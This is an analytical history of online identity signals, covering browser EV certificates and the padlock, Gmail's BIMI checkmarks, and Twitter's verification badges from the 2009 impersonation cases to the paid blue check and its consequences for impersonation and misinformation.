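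Even a user who watched for the company name could not be sure where to expect it. Daniel Marschall defended the display because he did look for it. He wrote that he would leave PayPal at once if the name were missing, and that he knew Google and PayPal always had EV certificates. Another participant pointed out that Google did not use them, and Jonathan Rudenberg had already mentioned that PayPal's certificate had not triggered the display in Chrome on Windows since early 2018.

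### The padlock

The padlock, which browsers had shown since the 1990s, meant only that the connection was encrypted. While encrypted sites were rare and certificates cost money, it may have loosely suggested a serious business, but it became a weaker sign as certificates became free and automatic. In the discussion that Thayer began, Callan partly blamed browser makers, because they had pushed every site to adopt encryption and had funded Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates. However, keeping encryption rare to preserve the padlock as a rough sign of honesty would have been a mistake, because encrypting the whole web protects everyone's traffic.

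Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) reports that only 14% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS in 2013, but by 2023 more than 95% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used it. Nearly all phishing sites also used HTTPS, so they displayed the lock icon too. In Google's 2021 research, only 11% of participants correctly understood the lock icon's precise meaning. Many thought it meant that a site was trustworthy, a mistake the FBI had warned the public about.

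Google redesigned the padlock in 2016 to reduce this confusion, with little success. It then tried a neutral icon for site settings, and people in the trial opened the settings more often without seeming confused. Chrome scheduled the replacement for version 117, due in September 2023, and kept its "not secure" warning for unencrypted sites. Chrome now flags the less common unencrypted sites instead of the encrypted ones, much as Thompson and colleagues had recommended for website identity.

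### Brand logos in Gmail

Four months before that release, on 3 May 2023, Google's *Expanding upon Gmail security with BIMI* (2023) announced a checkmark in Gmail to help people tell legitimate senders from impersonators. It would appear for senders who used Brand Indicators for Message Identification (BIMI), a standard for showing a company's logo beside its messages. Gmail had adopted BIMI in 2021, and the checkmark would be shown in addition to the logo.

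The sender needs a Verified Mark Certificate for its logo from an authority such as Entrust or DigiCert. *Gmail now offers a new checkmark for emails* (Bailey and Hall, 2023) explains that the logo must be a registered trademark. Entrust began working on these certificates in 2017 and issued the first in September 2019, the month Chrome was due to move company names out of the address bar. A trademark is closer than a legal name to what customers recognise, and in 2018 Rowley and Hollebeek suggested requiring one for EV certificates. However, unrelated companies may hold similar trademarks in different countries or trades.

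Gmail must also check that each message comes from the company that owns the logo. At first it accepted either of two standard tests. The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets a domain owner publish a list of servers that may send its mail, and the receiving service checks the sending server against the list. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a cryptographic signature to each message, which the receiving service checks against a key the domain owner published.

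Within a month, scammers had got past the checks. CyberScoop's *Security professional's tweet forces big change to Google email authentication* (2023) reports that Chris Plummer, a cybersecurity professional in New Hampshire, received an email with the blue checkmark that claimed to come from the delivery company UPS. By his account, it had travelled from a Facebook account through a British network and Microsoft's mail service to Gmail. A commenter quoted by SC Media said the likely weakness was that UPS used Microsoft for its email, so Microsoft's servers were on its SPF list and a scammer could pass the SPF check by sending through them. The logo had been correctly verified, but Gmail displayed it on a message that UPS had not sent.

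Plummer reported the flaw on 31 May, and Google closed the report as "won't fix – intended behavior". Google reopened it the next day after he appealed and complained on Twitter, then announced that senders would need to pass the DKIM test to get the checkmark. Rudenberg reproduced the attack through Microsoft's service and reported it to Microsoft, which replied that the receiving mail provider was responsible for checking where messages came from. Google's new rule blocked the route Plummer found, but it would not stop a thief who sent messages from a hijacked UPS account, because UPS's own mail system would sign them.

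## Free badges for prominent accounts, 2009 to 2022

While certificate authorities were checking company names for web browsers, Twitter let anyone open an account under any name. In the summer of 2008, a user called "Janet" joined conversations there as a representative of the oil company Exxon Mobil, using an account named ExxonMobilCorp. Web Strategist's *How “Janet” Fooled the Twittersphere (and me)* (2008), a blog post by one of the people she fooled, reports that the truth came out after about three days. A commentator had praised Exxon for its efforts, and the company replied that the account wasn't theirs.

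In February 2009, an account impersonating the Dalai Lama had 13,000 followers by a Sunday night, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dalai Lama imposter escorted from Twitter* (2009). Twitter suspended it the next day, after his real office got in touch. By then the news agency AFP had reported his arrival on Twitter as fact. Owens (2009), in *How Celebrity Imposters Hurt Twitter’s Credibility*, explained that Twitter's small staff could not watch thousands of new users a day, so they often relied on the victim to complain. Celebrities could also struggle to prove that their own accounts were genuine. The basketball player Shaquille O'Neal found someone already tweeting as him, opened an account called THE_REAL_SHAQ, and phoned one of his followers to prove that it was his.

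### The lawsuit and the first badges

Tony La Russa, manager of the St. Louis Cardinals baseball team, sued Twitter in early May 2009. An unknown user had opened an account with his name and photograph and used it to joke about drunk driving and about two Cardinals pitchers who had died. La Russa claimed trademark infringement, cybersquatting and misuse of his name and likeness. The Digital Media Law Project's case file, *La Russa v. Twitter, Inc* (2009), notes that the profile carried the line "Bio Parodies are fun for everyone" and that Twitter took the page down hours after he sued. His lawyer had reportedly contacted the company before the suit and received no reply.

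The San Francisco Chronicle reported La Russa's suit against Twitter on 10 May 2009, but it wasn't widely covered until June. On 5 June the Associated Press reported that Twitter had settled and would pay La Russa's legal fees. Twitter denied this in a blog post the next day, called the suit "bordering on frivolous", and said it would test "Verified Accounts" that summer. La Russa dropped the case on 26 June. His lawyer told the court that Twitter had paid nothing for the dismissal (McCoy, 2009, *Notice of Dismissal of Complaint with Prejudice*).

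People who worked on the badge traced the need for it to Oprah Winfrey, according to *A Working History of the Verified Internet* (2024), by the research institute Data & Society. Winfrey sent her first tweet on live television on 17 April 2009, when Twitter had about 35 employees, and gained 100,000 followers within moments. Famous users were arriving quickly, and some, such as the rapper Kanye West, were complaining loudly about impostors. Many accounts of the badge instead treat the lawsuit as its cause, an easy inference because Twitter dealt with both in one post. CBS News' *A former White Sox manager's connection to Twitter's verification check mark history* (2023), for example, says Twitter unveiled the seal in response to La Russa.

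Former staff recalled this about fifteen years later, and they may prefer a story about celebrities to one about a lawsuit. Still, the complaints of 2008 and early 2009 show that the problem existed before La Russa sued. His lawsuit may have sped up the announcement, and it certainly drew attention to it.

The first badges appeared on 12 June 2009, on the accounts of Winfrey, O'Neal and the actor Ashton Kutcher. AFP's *Twitter dabbling with verifying identities* (2009) counted dozens of other people tweeting in Kutcher's name. Twitter offered the trial to public officials, public agencies and "other well known individuals at risk of impersonation". It left out businesses at first, although a fake company representative had caused one of the earliest scandals. Everyone else had to wait because checking people took staff time. Twitter also suggested confirming an account by checking whether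 the person's official website linked to it. This method took no staff time and was open to anyone with a website.

### How Twitter checked people

Early vetting depended on personal contacts. Staff dealt with agents, managers or the celebrities themselves, some of whom stopped by the office. Twitter later hired a "VIP liaison", and stars sometimes texted the company's founders to ask for a badge. Confirmation from an agent Twitter already knew was good evidence that an account was genuine. But the method favoured people with agents, and it left a small American team to decide who counted as famous in countries it knew little about. Data & Society gives the example of football players, who had large numbers of impersonators.

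By 2010 Twitter had closed the trial and was telling the public that it could not apply, but it continued to choose people to verify. In *What It's Like Being Verified on Twitter*, the blogger Dash (2013) described what happened after he was invited. He clicked through a short test on how to tweet effectively. Twitter then advised him to "increase your trustworthiness by following other verified users", beginning with a politician whom he declined to follow. Finally, it asked for a phone number so that staff could reach him about security problems with the account. Most of these steps taught him how to behave as a verified user, so Twitter must have done most of whatever checking established his identity before inviting him.

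Formal criteria came later. In the last version of the policy, which X's *Legacy Verification policy* preserves, an account had to be authentic, notable and active. Applicants could prove authenticity in three ways: a link from an official website that mentioned the account, an email address at a relevant official domain, or, for individuals only, a photograph of a passport or other government document. An individual could use a website or email address only if the organisation behind it already had a badge, so a reporter at an unverified local paper had to send a photograph of a government document.

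Twitter could also require evidence of prominence, such as links to at least five articles about a government agency, or five from the previous six months about a candidate for office. Candidates had to be running for state or national office, so someone running for mayor did not qualify in that category, even if they had been impersonated. The policy excluded parody accounts, fan accounts and most pets. It also let Twitter remove the badge when an official left office or a user changed their handle, since either change can make a badge out of date.

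### The copies

Other platforms adopted the badge and its vocabulary, but each changed the conditions for receiving it. Xiao and colleagues listed the schemes as they stood in January 2023.

| Platform | Year given for launch | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 2013 | Notable, unique, authentic |
| Instagram | 2014 | Notable, unique, authentic |
| TikTok | 2019 | Active, authentic, complete, notable, secure |
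| Snapchat, for "Snap Stars" | 2019 | Engagement, public audience, authenticity, notability, quality |
| Snapchat, for businesses | 2021 | Authentic, notable |
| YouTube | 2022 | Authentic, complete, 100,000 subscribers |

The date for YouTube is probably that of a revision, because the newsletter Platformer was already describing its subscriber threshold in August 2021. Facebook and Instagram used "unique" to mean that a person or business could normally have only one verified account, which Twitter's criteria did not require. Snapchat's "engagement" and "quality" criteria and YouTube's threshold of 100,000 subscribers do not show who runs an account, although a channel that large is a tempting one to copy.

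The dating app Tinder did not require prominence for its badge. From 2020 any user could copy a set of poses in selfies, which staff compared with the profile. Platformer's *What Twitter should copy from Tinder* reported that most Tinder users near its author had a blue checkmark a year later. Tinder called wrong approvals "almost statistically insignificant" but gave no figure. The check suited dating, where people mainly want to know whether someone looks like their photographs, but it would not have helped users find the real account of a prominent person such as the Dalai Lama.

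### How an identity check became a rank

In 2009 Twitter offered the badge as a remedy for impersonation. By 2013, its *FAQs about verified accounts* stated that the badge "helps users discover high-quality sources of information", so readers had reason to take it as a recommendation. According to the same page, Twitter concentrated on "highly sought users" in fields such as music, fashion and government, and verified business partners "from time to time".

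The badge also brought privileges. According to giovanh, verified users had special notification filters, and at one time extra safety tools, that other people would have found just as useful. Many users also believed that Twitter's ranking favoured badged accounts. In *Verifiably True*, Dash (2021) wrote that he had asked hundreds of people who wanted a badge what it meant to them. Those in technology and the media mentioned filters and reach. Others had vaguer hopes, and several men said they needed a badge because they were about to release a mixtape.

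In July 2016 Twitter began letting anyone apply for verification through an online form. Twitter (2016) put the number of verified accounts at close to 187,000, or roughly one for every 1,700 of its 320 million monthly users. The test was now whether an account was "of public interest". Twitter's *Request to verify an account* listed what applicants needed, including a confirmed phone number and email address, a biography, two pictures and a website. Applicants also had to explain why Twitter should verify them and supply links that showed their "newsworthiness". Twitter did not always ask for a scan of an identity document, so the process tested importance more than identity.

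When Twitter opened its verification application form to the public, its refusals became visible. Within a day, Nieman Lab was collecting examples of the same rejection letter. It pointed out that 12,000 followers put an account far above the average, and that some rejected applicants had many more. One already had a badge from Facebook. When staff had chosen accounts privately, they might not have noticed an account that lacked a badge, but now some users knew that Twitter had considered them and refused.

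### Jason Kessler's badge

In November 2017 Twitter verified Jason Kessler, who had organised that August's white nationalist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, where a man drove a car into a crowd and killed a counter-protester. Twitter paused the programme after two days of criticism. Its support team wrote that it had meant the badge to authenticate identity, but that people read it as "an endorsement or an indicator of importance". Jack Dorsey, the chief executive, said that staff had followed the policy correctly and that "the system is broken". Social Media Today's *Does being verified on Twitter matter?* reproduces a post in which Ed Ho, who ran the consumer product, wrote "We knew it was busted". He added that Twitter should have stopped at the start of the year.

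The badge had correctly served its original purpose of confirming identity, since the account did belong to Kessler. People objected that he had the same mark as journalists, health agencies and film stars. A few days later, Twitter conceded part of the point, admitting that it had given verified accounts visual prominence and so deepened the impression that it approved of them.

Twitter then changed the rules so that users could lose their badges for their conduct, including conduct outside Twitter, and it removed Kessler's. This settled the row but made the confusion worse, because once Twitter took badges from people whose behaviour it disliked, readers could reasonably assume that it tolerated the behaviour of those who kept them. Removing the badge also did not help readers tell the real Kessler from a fake one. A platform can instead punish a user by limiting or suspending the account,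 which does not change what an identity badge means on other accounts.

The public application form stayed closed for three and a half years. Twitter continued to verify some people on its own initiative, and from March 2020 it worked with health authorities to give badges to hundreds of experts on COVID-19. That made sense in an emergency, but Twitter was now using the badge to mark whose advice deserved attention, an interpretation it had rejected in 2017.

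### The takeover of July 2020

On 15 July 2020 the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Bill Gates, Elon Musk, Apple and others posted nearly identical offers to send back double any bitcoin sent to a certain address. The attackers had phoned Twitter employees, posed as the company's IT staff and collected passwords through a fake login page. They used the passwords to reach internal tools that let them change an account's email address and reset its password.

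Twitter found that the attackers had targeted 130 accounts, tweeted from 45 and opened the private messages of up to 36. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated and found that they had taken about $118,000 in bitcoin. Cryptocurrency companies blocked payments worth more than $1 million, so many more people believed the offer than lost money to it.

Nobody knows how many of the victims would have paid if the accounts had had no badges. Obama's account had more than 100 million followers and a long history, which alone would have persuaded many. But the badge removed a reason to hesitate. Someone who suspected the offer was fake could look for the blue check, read the handle, or follow the link from an official website, as Twitter had been advising since 2009. Each check would have confirmed that the account was genuine, but not that its owner had written the post.

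The badge also made things worse when Twitter responded to the attack. Twitter could not quickly tell which accounts the attackers controlled, so it stopped most verified accounts from tweeting for several hours. People had learned to rely on those accounts for official news. An Illinois office of the National Weather Service could not tweet a tornado warning during the lockout. If an agency had switched to a spare account, that account would have had no badge and would have looked like an impostor's.

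Twitter could have foreseen that people would hijack verified accounts. Months before it launched the badge, pranksters had broken into several famous accounts, and in February 2009 somebody posted obscenities from the singer Miley Cyrus's account. Verification was never meant to prevent takeovers, but each badge made an account more valuable to steal, so the employees who could reset the passwords of badged accounts had more to protect than in 2009.

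### The relaunch and its mistakes

Twitter announced in November 2020 that it would bring back applications for verification. It acknowledged that "there are many verified accounts on Twitter who should not be", as quoted in Tubefilter's *Twitter To Relaunch Account Verification In 2021*. It published a draft policy and received more than 22,000 survey responses in two weeks. In *Relaunching verification*, published that December, Twitter promised to begin automatically removing badges on 20 January 2021 from accounts that were inactive or lacked basic details such as a profile picture. Fortune's *How to get verified on Twitter* (2021) reports that 360,000 accounts had badges when the new rules took effect, nearly twice the 2016 figure.

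The new form opened on 20 May 2021 with six categories:

- government
- companies, brands and non-profit organisations
- news organisations and journalists
- entertainment
- sports and gaming
- activists, organisers and other influential individuals

Scientists, academics and religious leaders had no separate category, although many survey respondents had asked for one, and had to apply as influential individuals. Written categories were fairer than giving badges to people who could contact a founder, but they still tied the badge to prominence, and events could make almost anyone worth impersonating. That spring, during a union vote at an Amazon warehouse in Alabama, many Twitter accounts claimed to belong to Amazon workers. Some were satire, and readers could not tell which. Platformer observed that the new rules did not solve this problem, because warehouse workers are not notable.

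Twitter received many requests and paused the form after about a week. It reopened, but in July a data scientist who posts as Conspirador Norteño found six badged accounts that were less than a month old and had never tweeted. Two of their profile pictures looked like stock photographs, and some of the others seemed to be AI-generated. TechSpot's *Twitter accidentally gave its blue tick verification badge to six fake accounts* reports that the six shared 976 followers, all from a network of at least 1,212 automated accounts.

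Twitter told the Daily Dot that it had "mistakenly approved" the applications. Thalen's *Twitter verified a number of bot accounts* also quotes Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, who suggested that a bribed or malicious employee might have been responsible. No evidence for that emerged, but a simple mistake also seems unlikely, because an account with no posts and no public existence should have failed on prominence before anyone checked whether its documents were genuine. Twitter stopped taking applications again in August and resumed on 23 September.

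An outsider spotted these six accounts, which shared nearly all the same followers. Twitter never published an audit of its approvals, so six out of some 360,000 can't be treated as an error rate. An impostor who behaved more naturally might have kept a badge for years.

### Badges for sale

Twitter forbade the sale of badges and threatened buyers and sellers with permanent suspension. The trade in Instagram badges was larger, because influencers and businesses could attract customers by appearing famous. Sellers had two ways to supply a badge.

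The first was to invent a career. In 2022 ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, described a scheme that made clients look like musicians. Its operators put tracks on Spotify and other streaming services under a client's name, arranged for articles about the supposed artist to appear online, and used this material to apply for a badge. Clients paid up to $25,000. One was a plastic surgeon in Toronto who was presented as a DJ. Meta, which owns Instagram, removed badges from more than 300 accounts after ProPublica contacted it.

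Most of these customers were using their own faces and running their own accounts, so they would have passed an identity check. They had faked their prominence. A passport is hard to counterfeit and is issued by a state, whereas a short article on an obscure website costs little and no one in particular is accountable for it. Any scheme that accepts press coverage as proof is open to this kind of forgery, including Twitter's, which relied on five news articles.

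The second way was to bribe an employee. In his comment on the six fake Twitter accounts, Stamos, who had run security at Instagram's parent company, wrote that "something similar" had happened at Instagram, where spammers had paid off an employee. He gave no details. Bribery is more dangerous than inventing a career because the employee can also skip the identity check, so an impostor can buy a badge as easily as someone who wants one for status.

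### How well it worked against impersonation

Before Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and began selling the blue check, a reader who saw one could be fairly confident that the named person or organisation ran the account, unless it had been stolen. Few wrong approvals are known. But the scheme covered so few genuine accounts that readers could learn little from a missing badge, as in the "strict but narrow" example in the first section.

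The account @PutinRF_Eng shows how little attention people paid to a missing badge. It opened in November 2012, mainly posted links about Vladimir Putin's public appearances, and collected about a million followers. It never had a badge, although the Kremlin's own English account did. Global News found that the leaders of India, Argentina, Austria, Greece and Kosovo had all tagged it in tweets from their official accounts. The missing badge was unlikely to alert ordinary readers if it did not alert government staff. Twitter suspended the account in November 2018, after Russian officials complained.

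*Identity Use and Misuse of Public Persona on Twitter*, by Köse, Veijalainen and Semenov, reports 6,477 profiles in late 2015 related to the names of leaders from the G20 group of large economies. Earlier that year, the researchers had sorted 579 Putin-related profiles by purpose. They classed 79, or 14%, as impersonation, though most of those were caricatures that few people would have taken for the president. Another 58 were parodies. The largest group was 295 personal accounts that had "Putin" in the name but were not about him. Profiles imitating Putin were therefore still present six years after Twitter introduced badges.

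By the end of 2015 Twitter had suspended 42 of the 579 accounts, 34 of which apparently belonged to people who just shared the name. @PutinRF_Eng, which then had about 228,000 followers, stayed up for three more years. The badge supplemented Twitter's suspension of impostors, which seems to have missed one of the most important accounts.

No reliable figures compare the rate of impersonation on Twitter before and after it introduced badges. Köse and colleagues began six years after the first badge, so they had no baseline, and their search for names couldn't show how many people an account deceived. Data & Society puts Twitter's impersonating accounts in the tens of millions but doesn't explain how they were counted. A useful comparison would have to define impersonation the same way before and after June 2009, adjust for Twitter's rapid growth, and measure how many readers each fake account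 misled. Twitter had the data to attempt this comparison but never published one.

In 2018, scammers copied Elon Musk's name and picture to promote cryptocurrency schemes in replies to his tweets. People fell for the scams even though Musk's account had a badge and the fake accounts did not. According to giovanh, Twitter responded by automatically suspending any account that changed its display name to "Elon Musk". This suggests that the company did not consider the badge a sufficient defence against impersonation.

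## The sale of Twitter's blue checkmark, 2022 to 2023

Elon Musk, whose name scammers had often copied, took over Twitter on 28 October 2022. Four days later he called the existing badge a "lords & peasants system" and promised a blue check to anyone who paid $8 a month for Twitter Blue, the company's subscription service. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), a ruling against X under European Union law, Twitter's staff wrote a long document before the launch that warned of confused users and of impersonation around elections. A former employee told the Commission that the decision-makers had received it.

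On 5 November an update to the iPhone app offered subscribers a blue check "just like the celebrities, companies and politicians you already follow". Connecticut Public (2022) reported that Twitter had named no requirement for the badge beyond the fee. Twitter postponed the launch to 9 November, the day after the US midterm elections, because the plan had raised fears of disinformation. Musk warned that he would permanently suspend impersonators who did not label themselves as parody. Staff had checked accounts before giving them legacy badges, but Twitter, which had just laid off about half its staff, would now rely mostly on catching impostors afterwards.

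### Three days in November

The badge went on sale on 9 November 2022 for $7.99 a month. Buyers needed a phone and a credit card, but Twitter did not check their identity. Within hours, badged accounts were posing as Donald Trump, George W. Bush, the basketball player LeBron James, Nintendo and Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX. Many were jokes, such as a fake BP account that tweeted, "Just 'cause we killed the planet doesn't mean we can't miss it."

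Ortutay explained in *Twitter blue checkmarks go offline after wave of imposter accounts* (2022) that only the note shown when a user clicked the badge distinguished paying accounts from notable ones. That note could be wrong. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, bought a badge for an account called @realEdMarkey, with Senator Ed Markey's permission to impersonate him. Markey (2022) complained in a letter to Musk that the note described the fake account as verified because he was a notable person in government. Readers who clicked the badge would therefore have been more convinced by the fake than those who didn't.

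Twitter tried to repair the damage by adding a grey "official" label to some prominent accounts. It introduced the label that week, dropped it a few hours later, and brought it back on the night of 10 November for companies such as Amazon, Nike and Coca-Cola. Many of the labels then disappeared again. On 11 November Twitter stopped selling the blue checkmark.

### What the insulin tweet cost

The most famous fake account impersonated the drug company Eli Lilly, using its logo and the handle @EliLillyandCo. At about 1:30 p.m. on Thursday 10 November, it announced free insulin in a tweet that collected more than 1,500 retweets and 10,000 likes. Eli Lilly apologised from its real account, @LillyPad, later that afternoon. Five hours after the apology the fake was still up, and one of Twitter's advertising staff publicly begged Musk to remove it.

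Eli Lilly's shares fell on Friday, but reports differ on how far, perhaps because they used prices from different times. *Lilly stock dips after fake Twitter profile makes bogus insulin announcement* (Buntz, 2022) gives a fall of about 4%, to $352.36. *Eli Lilly gets caught up in Twitter mess* (Pharma Manufacturing) gives 4.5%, and *A fake Eli Lilly tweet drove its stock down* (Mendoza, 2022) gives more than 5%. The company was worth about $330 billion, so even a 4% fall comes to about $13 billion. One tweet that blamed the fake for costing Eli Lilly billions got more than 380,000 likes.

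The timing makes that doubtful. The New York market stayed open for two and a half hours after the fake tweet, so investors who believed it could have sold on Thursday. By Friday morning the company had disowned the tweet and Twitter had suspended the account. Shares in other drug companies also fell. Mendoza reported drops of about 5.1% for Novo Nordisk and 4.5% for Sanofi, and the Washington Post described Eli Lilly's fall as in line with other health care stocks.

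The fake tweet probably explains little of the fall in Eli Lilly's share price, but the rivals' losses do not entirely rule it out, because both companies also sell insulin. Mendoza quoted a public health researcher who thought the market had noticed how angry people were about drug prices, which could have hurt all three companies. Eli Lilly declined to comment on the cause, and Xiao and colleagues judged it "difficult to ascertain".

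People also blamed a fake account for a fall in the shares of the weapons maker Lockheed Martin. The account, @LockheedMartini, with an extra "i", announced a halt to sales to Saudi Arabia, Israel and the United States. NDTV's *Did firms lose billions due to fake Twitter accounts with blue tick* notes that the shares fell about 5% the same day, but that other users pointed to a fall across the defence industry.

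There is better evidence that Twitter itself lost money. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Press Herald, Eli Lilly's executives had halted all Twitter advertising by Friday morning and paused posts from the company's corporate accounts worldwide. Omnicom Media Group, which buys advertising for companies such as Apple and McDonald's, advised its clients to pause their Twitter advertising too. Advertising brought in about 90% of Twitter's revenue, so selling the badge for $8 put much larger sums at risk.

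### The relaunch of December 2022

On 25 November Musk promised gold checks for companies, grey ones for governments and blue ones for individuals, and said staff would authenticate every account by hand. Twitter Blue went back on sale on 12 December, at $8 a month on the web and $11 on iPhones. Twitter now required a confirmed phone number and an account at least 90 days old, and reviewed each subscriber before showing the badge. Gold checks immediately replaced the "official" label on some business accounts, and grey checks followed.

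Fowler tested these rules with his second fake Markey, the renamed account @SenatorEdMarkey from the first section. According to his column, which the site Prasashan republished, Twitter made him wait seven days after the name change before he could subscribe. He bought the temporary phone number for $15 at a shop that did not ask for a name or identification. The badge appeared seven days after he subscribed, although the account was registered with a random Gmail address rather than one at senate.gov. The test took two weeks and cost about $23.

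The badge on Markey's real account at that point carried a note calling it a legacy account that "may or may not be notable". Business Insider reported that Twitter later suspended the fake account.

Still, the relaunch seems to have helped. Fowler wrote in January 2023 that Twitter had not returned to the impersonation of November. The two-week wait made most jokes about the day's news out of date, and reviewers had a chance to notice a famous name. The wait was a smaller obstacle to someone who prepared several old accounts in advance.

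### Public bodies without badges

Twitter announced in March 2023 that it would end legacy verification, and on 20 April it removed the blue check from accounts that did not pay. Reported counts of accounts with legacy badges ranged from about 300,000 to 400,000. An analysis by Travis Brown, a software developer in Berlin, found that fewer than 5% of these accounts, or at most 20,000, appeared to have subscribed by then.

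The marks now differed by type of holder as well as by price.

| Mark in April 2023 | Who could have it | Price a month |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | Subscribers with a confirmed phone number | $8 on the web, $11 in phone apps |
| Gold | Organisations | From $1,000, plus $50 for each affiliated account |
| Grey | Governments and their affiliates | Free |

Separate colours were an improvement because they let readers tell governments from subscribers. But Twitter did not explain how it awarded the grey mark. O'Brien and Foody's *Removal of blue checks from high-profile accounts sows confusion on Twitter* (2023) reported that the US National Weather Service's main account and some regional branches had one, while the New Jersey branch, which people had followed during a tornado earlier that month, had no mark. Minneapolis waited about three weeks for a grey check on its main account, and its health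 department still had none. The gold mark cost at least $12,000 a year, a minor expense for a company like Nike but a significant one for a local newspaper.

The next morning, fake accounts for Chicago's mayor, the city's transport department and the Illinois transport department announced that Lake Shore Drive, a major road, would close to private traffic the following month. They copied the real accounts' photographs, descriptions and website links. Their handles differed slightly and they had far fewer followers, but none of the three genuine accounts had a blue or grey check to set it apart. Twitter suspended at least one of the fakes that day.

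New York City's government tweeted that its account was authentic, and a spoof account with 36 followers replied, "No, you're not." Neither account had a blue check, according to Ortutay (2023) in *Musk's Twitter drops labels calling global media groups like NPR 'government-funded'*. A fake Pope Francis account then sided with the spoof. According to Route Fifty's *Twitter turmoil prompts agencies to plan for social media upsets* (2023), the city pointed to its grey checkmark as proof, but this helped only readers who knew what the grey checkmark meant.

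People impersonated public bodies long before Twitter sold badges. In 2014, Fairfax County, Virginia, had to deny fake school closures during a winter storm, according to Fortune (2022). In April 2023, many genuine agencies lost their badges, which had been the easiest way to show that their accounts were real. In a worse case during the fighting in Sudan that month, an account with a blue check posed as the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group whose real account had no check, and announced the death of the group's leader, according to Joe.My.God., a blog quoting The Hill.

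If 5% of well-known people and organizations subscribe, in line with Brown's figure, and 5% of their impostors do too, the blue check doesn't help a reader identify the genuine account. If 10% of impostors subscribe, an account with the check is more likely to be fake than one without it, so the check becomes a weak warning sign.

Musk also gave some badges away. After the removal, the author Stephen King, the actor William Shatner and LeBron James had blue checks with notes attributing them to a subscription and a verified phone number. King said he had not subscribed or given Twitter a phone number, and Musk said he was paying for all three himself. The note on King's badge was false on both points, although the account was his.

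### The Pentagon image

On the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture of a large plume of smoke, supposedly near the Pentagon, spread on Twitter. It was probably AI-generated. Nick Waters of Bellingcat, which investigates using public material, pointed out that the fence in the picture merged into the crowd barriers and that nobody else had posted anything from the scene.

The fake AI photo of an explosion at the Pentagon first appeared on Facebook, on an account that also posted about the QAnon conspiracy theory. The Twitter accounts that spread it included the Russian state broadcaster RT, the financial site ZeroHedge, which subscribed to Twitter Blue, and a paid account called Bloomberg Feed that was unconnected to Bloomberg News. The Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) reports that the S&P 500 index of American shares fell about 0.3% shortly after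 10 a.m. and quickly recovered. Local authorities denied the story within about 20 minutes, according to the AI Incident Database, and Twitter suspended Bloomberg Feed that morning.

It is hard to say how much the badges contributed. RT and ZeroHedge had large audiences, and a falsehood from either would have spread without a check. The badge mattered most for Bloomberg Feed, because readers who remembered the old rules would have taken it as confirmation that the name was real. Twitter had also removed the "state-affiliated" label from RT a month earlier, so readers no longer saw that warning. Michigan Public's *Fake viral images of an explosion at the Pentagon* (2023) reports that many other accounts that spread the image also had blue checks.

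A similar chain of posts moved the market two years later. In April 2025 an account with a blue check and about 1,100 followers posted that the White House was considering a pause in its new tariffs. According to Michigan Public (2025), dozens of other accounts with blue checks reshared it, and shares rallied around 10:12 a.m. About a minute later, it was repeated by an account called Walter Bloomberg, which had more than 850,000 followers and was also unconnected to the news agency. Reuters and CNBC also reported the claim before it proved false. Their journalists had access to better evidence than a checkmark, so the badge was at most one cause among several.

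### Counting false posts

Two investigations of the Israel-Hamas war in October 2023 tried to measure whether badged accounts spread more falsehoods than others, which individual cases cannot show.

*'Verified' Users on X Account for 73 Percent of the Most Viral* (Brewster, Howard and Schimmel, 2023) reports a study by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. The researchers chose ten false or unsubstantiated claims, such as that Ukraine had sold weapons to Hamas. For each claim, they took the 25 posts with the most likes, reposts, replies and bookmarks between 7 and 14 October 2023. Accounts with a checkmark wrote 186 of the 250 posts, or 74%. The 250 posts had more than 100 million views in total, and 79 of them carried Community Notes, X's name for corrections written by volunteers.

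The 74% needs to be compared with the share of the most popular true posts about the war that came from badged accounts, which NewsGuard did not do. If that share was also about three-quarters, the figure would show only that subscribers write most popular posts. The share is probably large, because people who pay to be seen tend to post a lot and X ranks their replies higher. The 74% could also be too low, since X lets subscribers hide their checkmarks.

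ProPublica and Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism took more than 200 claims that fact-checkers had found misleading and searched for posts by badged accounts that repeated them in the first month of the war. They found 2,000 posts, with half a billion views in total. Because they searched only badged accounts, their findings do not establish what share of all such posts came from subscribers. They do show that X was selling badges and better placement to accounts that spread misleading claims to very large audiences.

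Xiao and colleagues analysed 2.85 million accounts over time and found that those promoting cryptocurrency were more likely to gain a blue check after Twitter changed its verification rules. Promoting cryptocurrency is not itself fraud, but people who do it can profit from looking trustworthy.

### When a fee deters

Musk defended the sale partly on grounds of fairness. He argued that the old badge had created a privileged class, and that selling it to anybody would end this. Twitter had indeed favoured people with agents or press coverage, and had refused many others who could easily have proved who they were. But Musk could have ended the privilege by offering everyone a free identity check. Tinder already gave ordinary users a badge for a selfie check. Selling the badge moved the privilege from prominent people to paying users, who also got better placement.

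Musk's second argument was that a fee makes bots, or automated accounts, expensive. Spammers profit by running very many of them at almost no cost. He added that spammers and impostors would lose their $8 if Twitter suspended them.

A monthly fee deters people who want a badge to make money only if they would spend more than the badge brings in before Twitter suspends the account. Their spending consists of the monthly fees plus the cost of preparing the account, such as a phone number.

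The results for a single month at $8, with no preparation cost, depend heavily on who is buying. The incomes in this table are invented.

| Buyer | Badged accounts | Extra income in a month | Fees in a month | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam network | 10,000 | $5,000 | $80,000 | Loses $75,000 |
| Fake customer service account | 1 | $400 | $8 | Gains $392 |
| Prankster | 1 | None | $8 | Pays $8 for the joke |
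| Government propaganda network | 500 | None | $4,000 | Spends an amount a state can ignore |

The $8 fee discourages spam but does almost nothing to stop impersonation, which the badge was invented to prevent. A spam network needs thousands of accounts, and if each one earns 50 cents, it will not buy badges for them. An impostor needs only one convincing account, so a fake customer service account that earns $400 will still buy a badge.

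Preparation costs raise the threshold only a little. With Fowler's $15 phone number added to the $8 fee, an impostor must earn more than $23 to profit. Deterring a scammer who expects to make $400 would take a $400 fee, which would drive away honest users first. Fewer than 5% of legacy account holders paid even $8. Some of the rest refused on principle rather than because of the price, but few would have paid fifty times as much.

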